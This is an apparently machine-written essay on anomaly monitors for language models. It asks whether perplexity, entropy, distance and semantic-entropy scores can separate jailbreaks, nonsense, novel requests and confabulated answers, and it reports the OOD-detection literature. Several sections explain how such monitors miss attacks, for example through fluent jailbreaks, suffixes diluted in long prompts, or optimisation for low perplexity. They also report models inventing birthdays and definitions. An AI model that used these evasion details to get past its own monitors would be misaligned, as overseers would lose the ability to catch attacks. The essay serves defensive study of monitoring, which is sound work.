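# Whether a single anomaly signal can tell attacks, nonsense, novelty and confabulation apart

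## The four conditions and the signals that monitors read

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chatbots answer questions by repeating that prediction until the answer is complete. A chatbot's operator may add a monitor, a second program that inspects each request or answer and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Many monitors use a single number, such as how low a probability the model assigns to the prompt, or how far the model's internal state is from its usual range. This number is called an anomaly signal, and the monitor treats values at one end of its scale as suspicious.

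Four conditions can push an anomaly score towards the anomalous end: an attack, meaningless input, unfamiliar but legitimate input, and an invented answer. An operator would want to refuse the attack, ask the sender of nonsense to try again, serve the unfamiliar request and check the invented answer, so it matters whether the operator can tell them apart from the score alone.

### Where each condition lies

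An attack is input that someone writes to make a model do what its developer or operator has forbidden. The most common kind here is the jailbreak. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". This definition depends on the sender's purpose, which is not in the text. A security trainer who pastes a known jailbreak into a chat to ask how it works sends almost the same text as someone who hopes it will work.

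Nonsense is input with no recoverable meaning, such as random characters or scrambled words. It is a property of the text itself, so its source doesn't matter. It also comes in degrees. *Spurious Prompts* (2026), a study of whether irrelevant prompts can steer language models, required between 65% and 90% of the tokens (words or word-parts) in each of its gibberish prompts to be pure gibberish, and at least half of those to contain digits, punctuation or other non-word marks.

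Novel input is meaningful and legitimate but unlike the reference set, the examples of normal use from which a monitor learns what is normal. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) gives the example of a horse detector, for which a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), researchers who work on novelty usually do not regard it as "erroneous, fraudulent, or malicious" and value it as material to learn from. The broader term out-of-distribution (OOD) covers anything drawn from a different source than the reference set. Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples, new domains and changes of style together as instances of one kind of shift.

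Someone has to choose the reference set, because it can't simply be everything the model has seen. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) points out that training corpora are so large that it is hard to define what they leave out. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, therefore defines OOD as different from the reference set for a particular deployment, regardless of what the model saw in training. The same question can then count as novel for one company's monitor and routine for another's.

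*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a fluent, wrong answer that the model makes up and that changes arbitrarily from one sample to the next. This excludes a common misconception that a model repeats every time, even though it is also false. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) instead reserves the word for a confident error that survives every rewording of the question, change of instruction and sampling setting tried. If any of these recovers the right answer, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion". So if a model answers a question about a drug correctly on some tries and wrongly on others, its wrong answers are confabulations under the first definition and semantic illusions under the second. The first definition is more useful for judging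 monitors, because signals that measure how much repeated answers disagree can only detect errors that vary.

Invented answers seldom look invented. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge at all.

### Five cases, and how they run together

Five inputs are enough to show the difficulty:

- An ordinary request. A user asks the model to make an email to a landlord more polite.
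- A garbled attack string. A search algorithm has assembled word fragments, symbols and punctuation that no person can read, but that lead the model to produce forbidden text.
- Random typing. Someone leans on the keyboard and presses enter.
- A question in a rarely seen language. A user asks in Faroese how to renew a driving licence, and the monitor's reference set is nearly all English.
- A question about an obscure person. A user asks for the birthday of a little-known researcher, and the model supplies a made-up date.

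The attack string and the random typing look alike to a human reader, and at least one signal fails to separate them. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, found that gibberish optimised to force a chosen output scored about as high on perplexity, a measure of improbability, as random tokens, although the two formed separate clusters inside the model.

Random typing can also produce strange output. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 responded to a garbled string. The output identified asking for clarification as the right step, then continued analysing the string for another 19,498 tokens until it reached the length limit. A monitor that checked only the output could have flagged this as an anomaly even though there was no attack.

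The Faroese question is innocent, but it may not look innocent once it is split into tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write in *Speech and Language Processing* that the world has about 7,000 languages, of which Google's Gemini was trained on 140 and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects. English tokens mostly match whole words, but in Jurafsky and Martin's German example, 12 words become 27 tokens. A Faroese question is presumably also split into smaller pieces than its English translation would be.

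The example of the obscure person has a real counterpart. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that it has rarely seen in training. The paper's analysis implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model, before the later training that turns it into an assistant, should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong at least. The question itself is short and grammatical, and only the name in it is unusual.

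That last case combines novelty with confabulation, and *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measures how often one leads to the other. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 plausible ones that appear nowhere in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents, then counted how often models answered questions about them instead of declining. Six widely used open models answered 33.4% of questions about what the invented thing meant, against 16.2% of questions about whether it existed. The rate varied far more between models than between the two kinds of question. Across the benchmark, Gemma 3-12B answered 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1-8B answered 7.3%. Jung and Gonen argue that the made-up names can stand in for real but rare ones. If so, unfamiliar input raises the risk of an invented answer by an amount that depends heavily on the model, and it is not enough for a monitor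 to detect that the input is unfamiliar if it is meant to detect invented answers.

### From text to probabilities

Monitors read the anomaly signals at different points in the model's computation. The model splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to each token's vector, using information from that token and the earlier ones. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's activation into one score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). It picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

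Jurafsky and Martin use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If "all" comes next, the token after it is "the" with probability 0.77, "your" with 0.17, "our" with 0.04 and "of" with 0.02.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four points on this path where one can measure uncertainty: the updates that the layers write, the activations, the token probabilities, and the meanings of whole answers. The signals relevant here come from the last three.

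Surprisal and perplexity are calculated from the token probabilities. The surprisal of a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. In the example, "all" has a surprisal of 0.82 and "that" has a surprisal of 2.53. To score a prompt, a monitor runs it through the model and looks up the probability of each token in the prompt. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal. For the two tokens "all the", the average surprisal is 0.54 and the perplexity is 1.72, equivalent to choosing among 1.72 equally likely tokens at each step.

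Token entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, uses the same probabilities but does not depend on which token came next. It measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. It is 1.21 after "for" and 0.71 after "all", where one continuation dominates.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The monitor has the model answer the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy across the groups. Ten ways of writing "Paris" form one group, so the entropy is 0, while ten different birthdays form ten groups and give an entropy of 2.30.

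The two remaining signals come from inside the model. The activation norm is the length of an activation vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A distance score asks instead how far the activation lies from the reference set. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

*d*(*h*) = √[(*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)],

where *h* is the activation, *μ* the average of the reference activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. Suppose normal activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and vary independently along the two. A shift of 5 units along the wide direction then counts as half a unit of distance, and the same shift along the narrow direction counts as five.

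### Why operators like these signals

They are cheap. The model computes activations and token probabilities anyway, so most of the signals cost one pass and a little arithmetic.

| Signal | What the monitor reads | What it needs beyond one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, perplexity | Probabilities of the tokens present | Normal examples to set a threshold |
| Token entropy | Spread of the next-token probabilities | Normal examples to set a threshold |
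| Activation norm | Length of one activation vector | Normal examples to set a threshold |
| Mahalanobis distance | Position of an activation | Normal examples to fit a centre and spread |
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of several answers | Repeated sampling and a way to compare meanings |

Semantic entropy takes the most compute, since Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers per question. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) adapts OOD scores into detectors of false answers that need no training and only one sample. Distance scores need a reference set, but it can be small. Saghir's has 200 to 250 examples per task.

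None of these signals needs labelled attacks. A one-class detector is fitted only to normal examples and flags whatever lies far from them. The alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations with labelled examples of what it should catch. Those examples take work to collect and may not match what turns up later. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for detecting out-of-distribution text, notes that it is hard to find training outliers that fully represent the ones a system will meet in use. A one-class detector avoids this problem because it trains on no outliers, but for the same reason it doesn't learn how an attack differs from a question in Faroese.

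### What counts as a good score

A signal becomes an alarm when someone sets a threshold. Suppose a monitor scores nine inputs, and higher scores are more suspicious. Four are attacks, which score 9, 8, 6 and 3. The other five are legitimate. The Faroese question scores 7, and four ordinary requests score 5, 4, 2 and 1. With the threshold at 5.5, the monitor flags three of the four attacks, a detection rate of 75%, and one of the five legitimate inputs, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 catches every attack but raises the false-alarm rate to 60%.

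AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random target case scores higher than a random normal one. Here, the attack scores higher in 16 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an attack and a legitimate input, so the AUROC is 0.80. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, attacks tend to look more normal than legitimate requests.

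Operators often have no example attacks to tune the threshold on. Hofmann and colleagues describe the usual research convention of setting it so that 95% of held-out normal examples pass. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5% for input that resembles those examples, but not for input that differs from them, such as Faroese text.

With the threshold at 5.5, the operator in the example receives four alarms, with scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6. The driving licence scored 7. Any threshold that let it through would also let through the attack that scored 6, and the operator can't tell from the score alone that the licence is different from the inputs that scored 8 and 6. So what does the operator learn from an alarm, beyond the fact that the score crossed the threshold?

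## What a threshold on one number can separate

A score ranks every input from least to most suspicious, and a threshold splits that ranking at one point. If attacks and unfamiliar requests have scores in the same range, no threshold can separate them. What an operator can learn from an alarm therefore depends on how much the scores of the different conditions overlap.

### Five overlapping groups

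Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, written N(mean, 1). Ordinary requests average 0, questions that lead to confabulation 1, novel requests 2 and nonsense 4. Half of the attacks are fluent and score like ordinary requests, and half are garbled strings that score like nonsense, as Cherepanova and Zou found for perplexity. The figures are invented, but we can use them to work out what each threshold would do.

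| Condition | Scores | Flagged at threshold 1 | Flagged at threshold 2 | Flagged at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | N(0,1) | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Confabulation | N(1,1) | 50.0% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Novelty | N(2,1) | 84.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
| Nonsense | N(4,1) | 99.9% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Attack | half N(0,1), half N(4,1) | 57.9% | 50.0% | 42.1% |

At threshold 2, the monitor flags half of the attacks and half of the novel requests, so an alarm is no evidence for an attack over a novel request. If the operator thought a novel request was ten times as likely as an attack before the alarm, it is still ten times as likely after it.

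Moving the threshold changes this, at a price. At threshold 1, an alarm favours novelty over attack by about 1.5 to 1. At threshold 3, it favours attack over novelty by about 2.6 to 1, but the monitor now misses 58% of attacks, and nonsense is twice as likely as an attack to set it off. No threshold helps with the fluent attacks, because the monitor flags them exactly as often as it flags ordinary requests. (These are shares of each condition. What the pile of alarms consists of also depends on how often each condition turns up in the traffic.)

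The AUROC for attacks against novel requests is exactly 0.5 here, the same as for a coin toss, even though the two groups' scores are distributed quite differently. Novel requests cluster around 2, where attacks are rare. If the groups are equally large, a request that scores exactly 2 is 7.4 times as likely to be novel as to be an attack. An operator could use two thresholds and flag everything below 0.66 or above 3.34, which would catch 74% of attacks and flag only 18% of novel requests. But this would also flag 74% of ordinary requests, because they score low, as the fluent attacks do. Using only one threshold therefore explains some of the poor separation, but most of it comes from different kinds of request getting the same score.

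### When one number is enough

It would be wrong to conclude from the example that no single number could ever work. For any one distinction that the operator can name, there is a best possible score, and it is a single number. Let *p*_in(*x*) be the probability density of normal inputs at *x*, roughly how common inputs like *x* are among normal ones, and let *p*_out(*x*) be the same for the inputs that the monitor should catch. The likelihood ratio is

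*r*(*x*) = *p*_out(*x*) / *p*_in(*x*).

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, shows that thresholding this ratio, *r*, gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) point out in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that any score that rises whenever *r* rises is equally good, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

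A classifier trained on examples of both kinds approximates such a score. If a share *α* of its training examples are targets, its ideal output is the probability

*π*(*x*) = *α* *r*(*x*) / (*α* *r*(*x*) + 1 − *α*),

which rises with *r*. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this "likelihood ratio trick" to avoid estimating either density separately. A probe trained on attacks and legitimate requests therefore also gives one number, and a threshold on that number may separate the two well. Fluent attacks and ordinary requests share a score in the invented example, but the texts still differ, and a classifier can use the difference.

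Such a score works for the distinction it was trained on. A score for attacks against everything else correctly gives low values to both a Faroese question and an English one, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Even the ideal ratio makes errors when the same input could come from either source. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible when the two distributions overlap. For example, if a security trainer and an attacker paste the same jailbreak, no score computed from the text alone could separate them.

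The more serious objection is that scores built only from normal data contain information about *p*_in but none about *p*_out. Most of the monitoring signals that take little compute are scores of this kind. Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that a detector can learn the task without seeing OOD data under some conditions but not under others. They argue that the favorable conditions hold in some practical settings. *A Closer Look* adds that detection is not always learnable even when the two distributions don't overlap. The theorems don't establish how serious the problem is for an actual monitor.

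### Rare is not the same as out-of-distribution

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the fullest argument against relying on density alone to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Density models estimate *p*(*x*), how common an input *x* is among normal ones. The operator wants the probability that *x* came from somewhere else, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to *p*(*x*|OOD)/*p*(*x*). In general, *p*(*x*) alone does not determine this ratio.

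Their simplest example has one dimension. Normal data follow N(0,1) and OOD data follow N(2,1). The points −2 and 2 both have a density of 0.054 under the normal data, so a density score ranks them as equally suspicious. But the ratio of OOD density to normal density at *x* is exp(2*x* − 2), which is 7.4 at *x* = 2 and 0.0025 at *x* = −2. The point at 2 is therefore more likely to be OOD, while the point at −2 is about 400 times more likely to be normal. Ranking by the true density of normal data gives an AUROC of 0.86, and ranking by the ratio gives 0.92.

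Suppose the monitor models normal data as N(*μ*,1), and someone has to choose *μ*. The choice *μ* = 0 fits the normal data perfectly, but Li and colleagues show that *μ* = −∞ is best for detection. Under a bell curve centred far to the left, density falls as *x* increases, so the model ranks inputs by *x*, just as the ratio does. Yet *μ* = −∞ fits the normal data infinitely badly. If the OOD data had been centred on −2, the best choice would have been +∞, and no one could have told from the normal data which case applied.

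Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real activations. They fitted bell curves to an image classifier's activations, as the Mahalanobis method does, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrix step by step towards one that treats all directions alike. Detection of OOD images improved as the fit to normal images got worse.

Not everyone accepts that density is the wrong quantity. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes density estimation on the training set as, in theory, the best OOD detection method. Järve and colleagues prove a version of that claim. If OOD data are spread evenly over the region where normal data occur, *p*_out is a constant *c*, the ratio is *c*/*p*_in(*x*), and ranking by rarity is optimal. So the disagreement is largely about whether anomalies are spread evenly. There is little reason to expect this of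 the conditions that concern an operator, since attackers choose where their inputs fall and questions in Faroese resemble one another.

*FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023) shows how badly a density score can fail. In its example, normal data follows N(0, 1) and OOD data follows N(0, 0.01), a narrow spike in the middle of the normal range. Normal data is densest at 0, yet the OOD density there is ten times higher. At 1, the ratio of OOD to normal density is practically zero. A density score would have an AUROC of about 0.06 here, meaning that it would rate a random OOD point as more normal than a random normal point about 94% of the time.

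Anomaly scores can also run backward outside toy examples. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), a density model fitted to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had an AUROC of 0.095 at detecting images from another set, so in about 90% of pairs it rated the foreign image as more normal than the CIFAR-10 image. The paper attributes the failure to background statistics largely unrelated to an image's content. Dividing the model's density by that of a second model, trained to capture only the background, raised the AUROC to 0.931. Saghir also reports backward scores in language models.

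That second model supplies the missing information. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* concedes that someone has to work out what the background is and train a model of it. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) argues that some of the successful methods work by comparing two datasets and differ mainly in how they construct the second one.

Rarity also depends on how one measures the input. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this is a problem even for a perfect density model. Under N(0,1), the point 0.5 has a density of 0.352 and the point 2 has a density of 0.054. Stretching the scale tenfold around 0.5, but not around 2, lowers the first density to 0.035. The point that was more common is now rarer, although the data are the same. A likelihood ratio compares two densities at the same point, so the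 stretch divides both equally and cancels out. Choosing which layer of a language model to monitor is a similar choice of scale, because each layer expresses the same text in different coordinates.

Järve and colleagues suggest that it may always be possible to transform the space so that OOD data become uniform and density becomes the right score. They leave this for future work, and finding the transformation would seem to require knowing where the OOD data are. In their experiments, though, densities estimated in an image classifier's activations instead of in the raw pixels matched the best existing detectors. The AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the normal set and the similar CIFAR-100 as OOD, and 0.731 with the roles reversed.

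A detector could also test whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, nearly all vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution have a length close to 64. The zero vector has the highest density, but its length of 0 is far from typical. This test requires choosing which property to measure, and Li and colleagues object that one could just as well use the average of the entries. That average is close to 0 for nearly all such vectors, so the zero vector would look typical.

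The same is true of how finely to divide the data. Li and colleagues imagine normal data containing 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A density model that captures how often each breed occurs would score any dog as about 100 times more anomalous than any cat, which doesn't help detect a car.

### How large the errors are

Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on image classifiers, models that assign each picture to a category from a fixed list. The normal images came from ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, which has related but different categories, from iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, and from Textures, which contains images of patterns such as stripes.

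To judge distance scores, they first estimated the best achievable result. They trained a linear classifier, which they called the Oracle, on activations from both normal and OOD images. An operator facing unknown anomalies could not do this. They argue that where the Oracle fails, the two kinds of image produce indistinguishable activations, so no method based on those activations can succeed. Even with the largest model tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the Oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%, measured as 1 minus the AUROC. A linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find, so the true minimum error could be somewhat lower.

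Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it images of dogs. It had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, and its activations for the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

In the larger models, much of the error arose instead because the Mahalanobis distance counts every direction in the activations, when only a few contained the distinction. When Li and colleagues used the OOD images to decide how many of the main directions to keep, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. A monitor fitted only to normal data can't make that choice. The useful directions also differed between kinds of anomaly, and those that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made iNaturalist and Textures harder to detect.

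*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found the same gap on different benchmarks between detectors that had seen OOD examples and detectors that had not. It also found that one benchmark's OOD set included a category from the training data. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some of the low scores in this literature may therefore reflect faulty tests, though Li and colleagues' gap appears on benchmarks without that flaw.

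Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty fail for another reason. They measure doubt about which label is right, and a normal image can raise that doubt. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mug and a lamp, each of which is a correct label. When Li and colleagues tested how well the scores separated ImageNet images that human annotators had given several labels from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The opposite error occurred with the striped images from Textures, where the classifiers were so confident that the scores did no better than chance.

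They then set the threshold so that 95% of normal images passed and counted how many OOD images also passed. Across 14 models and the three OOD collections, each of four common uncertainty scores missed over 60% of the OOD images on average. A random score would have missed 95%, so the scores carried some information, but far too little to rely on. ResNet-18, a small and older model, missed up to 86% of ImageNet-OOD, while ViT-G/14 DINOv2 missed between 45% and 56% of it and about a third to a half of Textures.

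The paper's only test on text used BART, a language model fine-tuned on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The out-of-distribution texts came from SNLI, which uses sentences from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with Wikipedia passages. BART's uncertainty scores missed 95% to 96% of the SNLI texts, which is no better than chance. For QNLI, the paper reports a figure above 92% in its text but 83% to 88% in its table.

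The SNLI result is less alarming than it looks, because SNLI poses the same three-way task as Multi-NLI with sentences from a different source, and a model that has learned the task properly should be confident on it. Li and colleagues make a similar point about images, that for mild shifts one may prefer a model that handles the shifted inputs well to a monitor that flags them. An operator would likewise prefer a model that can handle the Faroese question to a monitor that flags it.

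### Attempts at repair

Li and colleagues tested the usual remedies. Adding a distance score to an uncertainty score helped on Textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections. Larger models trained on more data did better but still fell short of the Oracle.

Training the classifier to be uncertain about some outliers improved detection on most of the OOD sets. It did not help with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that look nothing like the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by over 10% on images of familiar things shown in an unfamiliar way, because the classifier had learned to be unsure about a wide range of inputs.

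A category for "anything else" had a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly placed bottles and cans in the extra category, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Labelled examples therefore give a monitor the missing *p*_out, but only for anomalies like those examples.

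### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A more principled remedy is to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a photograph shows two things. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having seen too little data to know which model is right. If novelty raises only the epistemic part, a monitor could use that part alone and avoid flagging inputs that are merely ambiguous.

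To compute the split, one needs a collection of models that all fit the training data, or a probability distribution over a model's parameters *θ*. The decomposition is

H(E[*p*(*y*|*x*,*θ*)]) = E[H(*p*(*y*|*x*,*θ*))] + I(*y*;*θ*),

where H is entropy and E is the average over the models. The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual models, the aleatoric part. The last term, the mutual information between label and parameters, measures how much the models disagree, and is the epistemic part.

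Suppose two models each assign probabilities to "cat" and "dog". If both assign 50:50, the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of their averaged prediction, is 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one assigns 99% to "cat" and the other 99% to "dog", the average is still 50:50 and the total is still 0.69, but each model's own entropy is only 0.06. The remaining 0.64 is epistemic. A score that reports only the total is therefore the same in both cases and can't be used to separate them.

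Li and colleagues object that the epistemic part is still uncertainty about the label. As normal data accumulate, fewer parameter settings fit them, and the models that still fit agree more, even on inputs unlike anything in the data. With unlimited normal data the epistemic part goes to zero, which would imply that OOD inputs no longer exist. They showed the effect with a final layer trained to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model with no epistemic part.

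The argument is strongest for a setup like this one, where a single simple layer has few ways to fit the data. In a large network, any amount of normal data may leave some parameters undetermined, so models that agree on normal inputs could still disagree on other inputs. But *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that size helps. In its experiments, epistemic uncertainty shrank as networks got wider, possibly because a wide network behaves like an average over many smaller ones. The paper recovered some of the lost uncertainty by extracting those smaller networks.

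*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared many such estimators on images and found that the theoretically appealing ones did poorly in practice. The Mahalanobis distance, however, did not correlate with how much human annotators disagreed about an image, so it did not confuse ambiguity with novelty. Pairing it with a separate score for ambiguity might therefore tell those two apart, but it would not separate a novel request from an attack at the same distance.

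### How far this applies to language models

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. A classifier trained on cats and trucks doesn't need to represent the features that distinguish dogs, whereas representing the language, subject and style of a text helps a language model predict the next token. Normal and anomalous inputs should therefore produce the same activations less often in language models, which is consistent with the gains that Li and colleagues saw in larger models. The other difficulty remains, because a score fitted only to normal inputs still can't identify which directions matter.

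Distance scores did better in tests on text. Lin and Gu trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort requests to a digital assistant by intent, and held back some intents as OOD. The Mahalanobis distance detected the unfamiliar intents with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.997 on four datasets. Lin and Gu then added a second score for closeness to Wikipedia text, as a rough stand-in for *p*_out, the missing half of the ratio. This raised the AUROC on every dataset, by between 0.002 and 0.04, a modest improvement in separating known requests from new ones. These tests did not cover whether the score could tell new requests from attacks.

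Uncertainty scores for language models have a problem that closely resembles the one with ambiguous images. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Nakov and Panov (2026) wrote 539 factual questions in three versions. One version had a single right answer. Another accepted any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The last left out so much context that the only good response was to ask what the user meant. The researchers tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including GPT-4.1.

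Questions with several right answers pushed the scores up. If *N* answers are equally good, a model that knows them all gives each a probability of 1/*N*, and the surprisal of any one of them is ln *N*. If a model is asked ten times for an animal that lives in the desert and gives ten different correct answers, the semantic entropy is 2.30, the same as for ten invented birthdays. Vague questions produced lower scores than ordinary wrong answers did, because the models hardly ever asked for clarification and instead settled on one reading and answered consistently.

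Goloburda and colleagues measured how well each score picked out bad answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. Averaged over the models, semantic entropy's performance fell from 0.589 on questions with one right answer to 0.425 on a mixture of all three versions. The performance of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.319. All 16 scores did worse on the mixture on average, though in two of the models several did slightly better on questions with multiple answers than on those with one. The questions were all short, factual and in English. A smaller test on two reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, showed the same decline, but only with scores that don't need token probabilities.

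Splitting total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts fits these cases poorly. Vagueness in a question looks like noise in the data, but the user can remove it by answering one clarifying question. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) instead divide uncertainty into ambiguity in the input, gaps in the model's knowledge, and randomness from sampling the answer. They found that the dominant part can change with the task and the size of the model. If so, the same score could mean different things in different deployments, even without an attack.

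The argument about density applies more directly to language models than to classifiers, because perplexity is the kind of density score that Li and colleagues criticise. Perplexity also reflects the density of the model's training text rather than that of the operator's reference set, which adds a complication.

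## Surprise at the input: perplexity

A perplexity filter scores a prompt before the model answers it. For a prompt of *t* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, the score is

PPL(*x*) = exp[ −(1/*t*) Σᵢ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) ],

the exponential of the average surprisal. A high score raises the alarm, and the usual target is the garbled attack string.

### Averages and windows

Suppose a request has 20 fluent tokens with a surprisal of 3 nats each (a nat is the unit of surprisal when using natural logarithms). Its perplexity is e³, about 20. If someone appends 20 garbled tokens at 9 nats each, the average surprisal rises to 6 nats and the perplexity to e⁶, about 403. Any threshold between 20 and 403 separates the two prompts.

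The same string is harder to detect in a longer request. After 200 fluent tokens, the 20 garbled ones raise the average only to 3.5 nats and the perplexity to about 35. A slightly unusual email could reach that perplexity without an attack.

A windowed filter avoids this dilution. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's report on attacks hidden in material such as emails that its model retrieves, describes one. The filter computes the surprisal of every token, divides the prompt into fixed-size windows and averages within each. It then scores the prompt by its highest window average. With 20-token windows, the garbled stretch scores e⁹, about 8,100, however much fluent text surrounds it.

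A two-word query in a rare language, at 9 nats per token, also scores about 8,100. It contains no fluent text to lower the average, so both kinds of filter give it the same score as the attack's highest-scoring window. Windowed filters are also more likely to flag ordinary prompts that contain one strange stretch, such as a serial number or a line of code, because they score that stretch separately.

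### Tests on attack strings

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both filters on attack strings produced by an optimizer, and both caught every one. Both also let through every prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, because the score measures odd wording, not harmful intent. Filtering flagged about one in ten benign prompts, averaged over the models tested. When the attacker also optimized for low perplexity, almost all the attacks got past the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one.

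The most detailed early study is Alon and Kamfonas's *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023). They generated 1,407 prompts with a public attack algorithm that appends a garbled suffix to a harmful request, and added 79 jailbreaks written by people. They compared these with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and instructions for writing Python code. They scored all the prompts with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the scores reflected how improbable the text was under GPT-2, regardless of which model the attacks targeted.

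Nearly 90% of the machine-made attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, and all of them scored above 200 except for one group that scored below 18. Prompts in that group still ended in the 20 spaced exclamation marks from which the algorithm starts its search. The row of marks is meaningless, but it has low perplexity because each mark is easy to predict after the first few. Alon and Kamfonas found that these prompts didn't work as attacks and set them aside. The prompts are still a problem for a monitor meant to detect nonsense, because this kind of nonsense has lower perplexity than most English.

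Some of the ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Most of these were very short, and Alon and Kamfonas traced the high scores to non-English words, mathematical expressions, code, misspellings and irregular symbols. For a few one-word messages, such as "Hi", "ok" and "continue", the calculation returned no value because a single token has no earlier token to predict it from. These messages are clear in a conversation, but the filter evaluated each one on its own.

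To compare detectors, the study used the F2 score,

F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*),

where *P* is precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, and *R* is recall, another name for the detection rate. F2 gives recall more weight. The best single threshold, close to 1,000, reached 87.2%. Alon and Kamfonas then trained a classifier on two numbers, perplexity and length in tokens, and F2 rose to 94.2%. Length helped because the attacks were long, each being a full request plus a suffix, whereas the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity were mostly a few words. It would be much less help with a long letter in Faroese.

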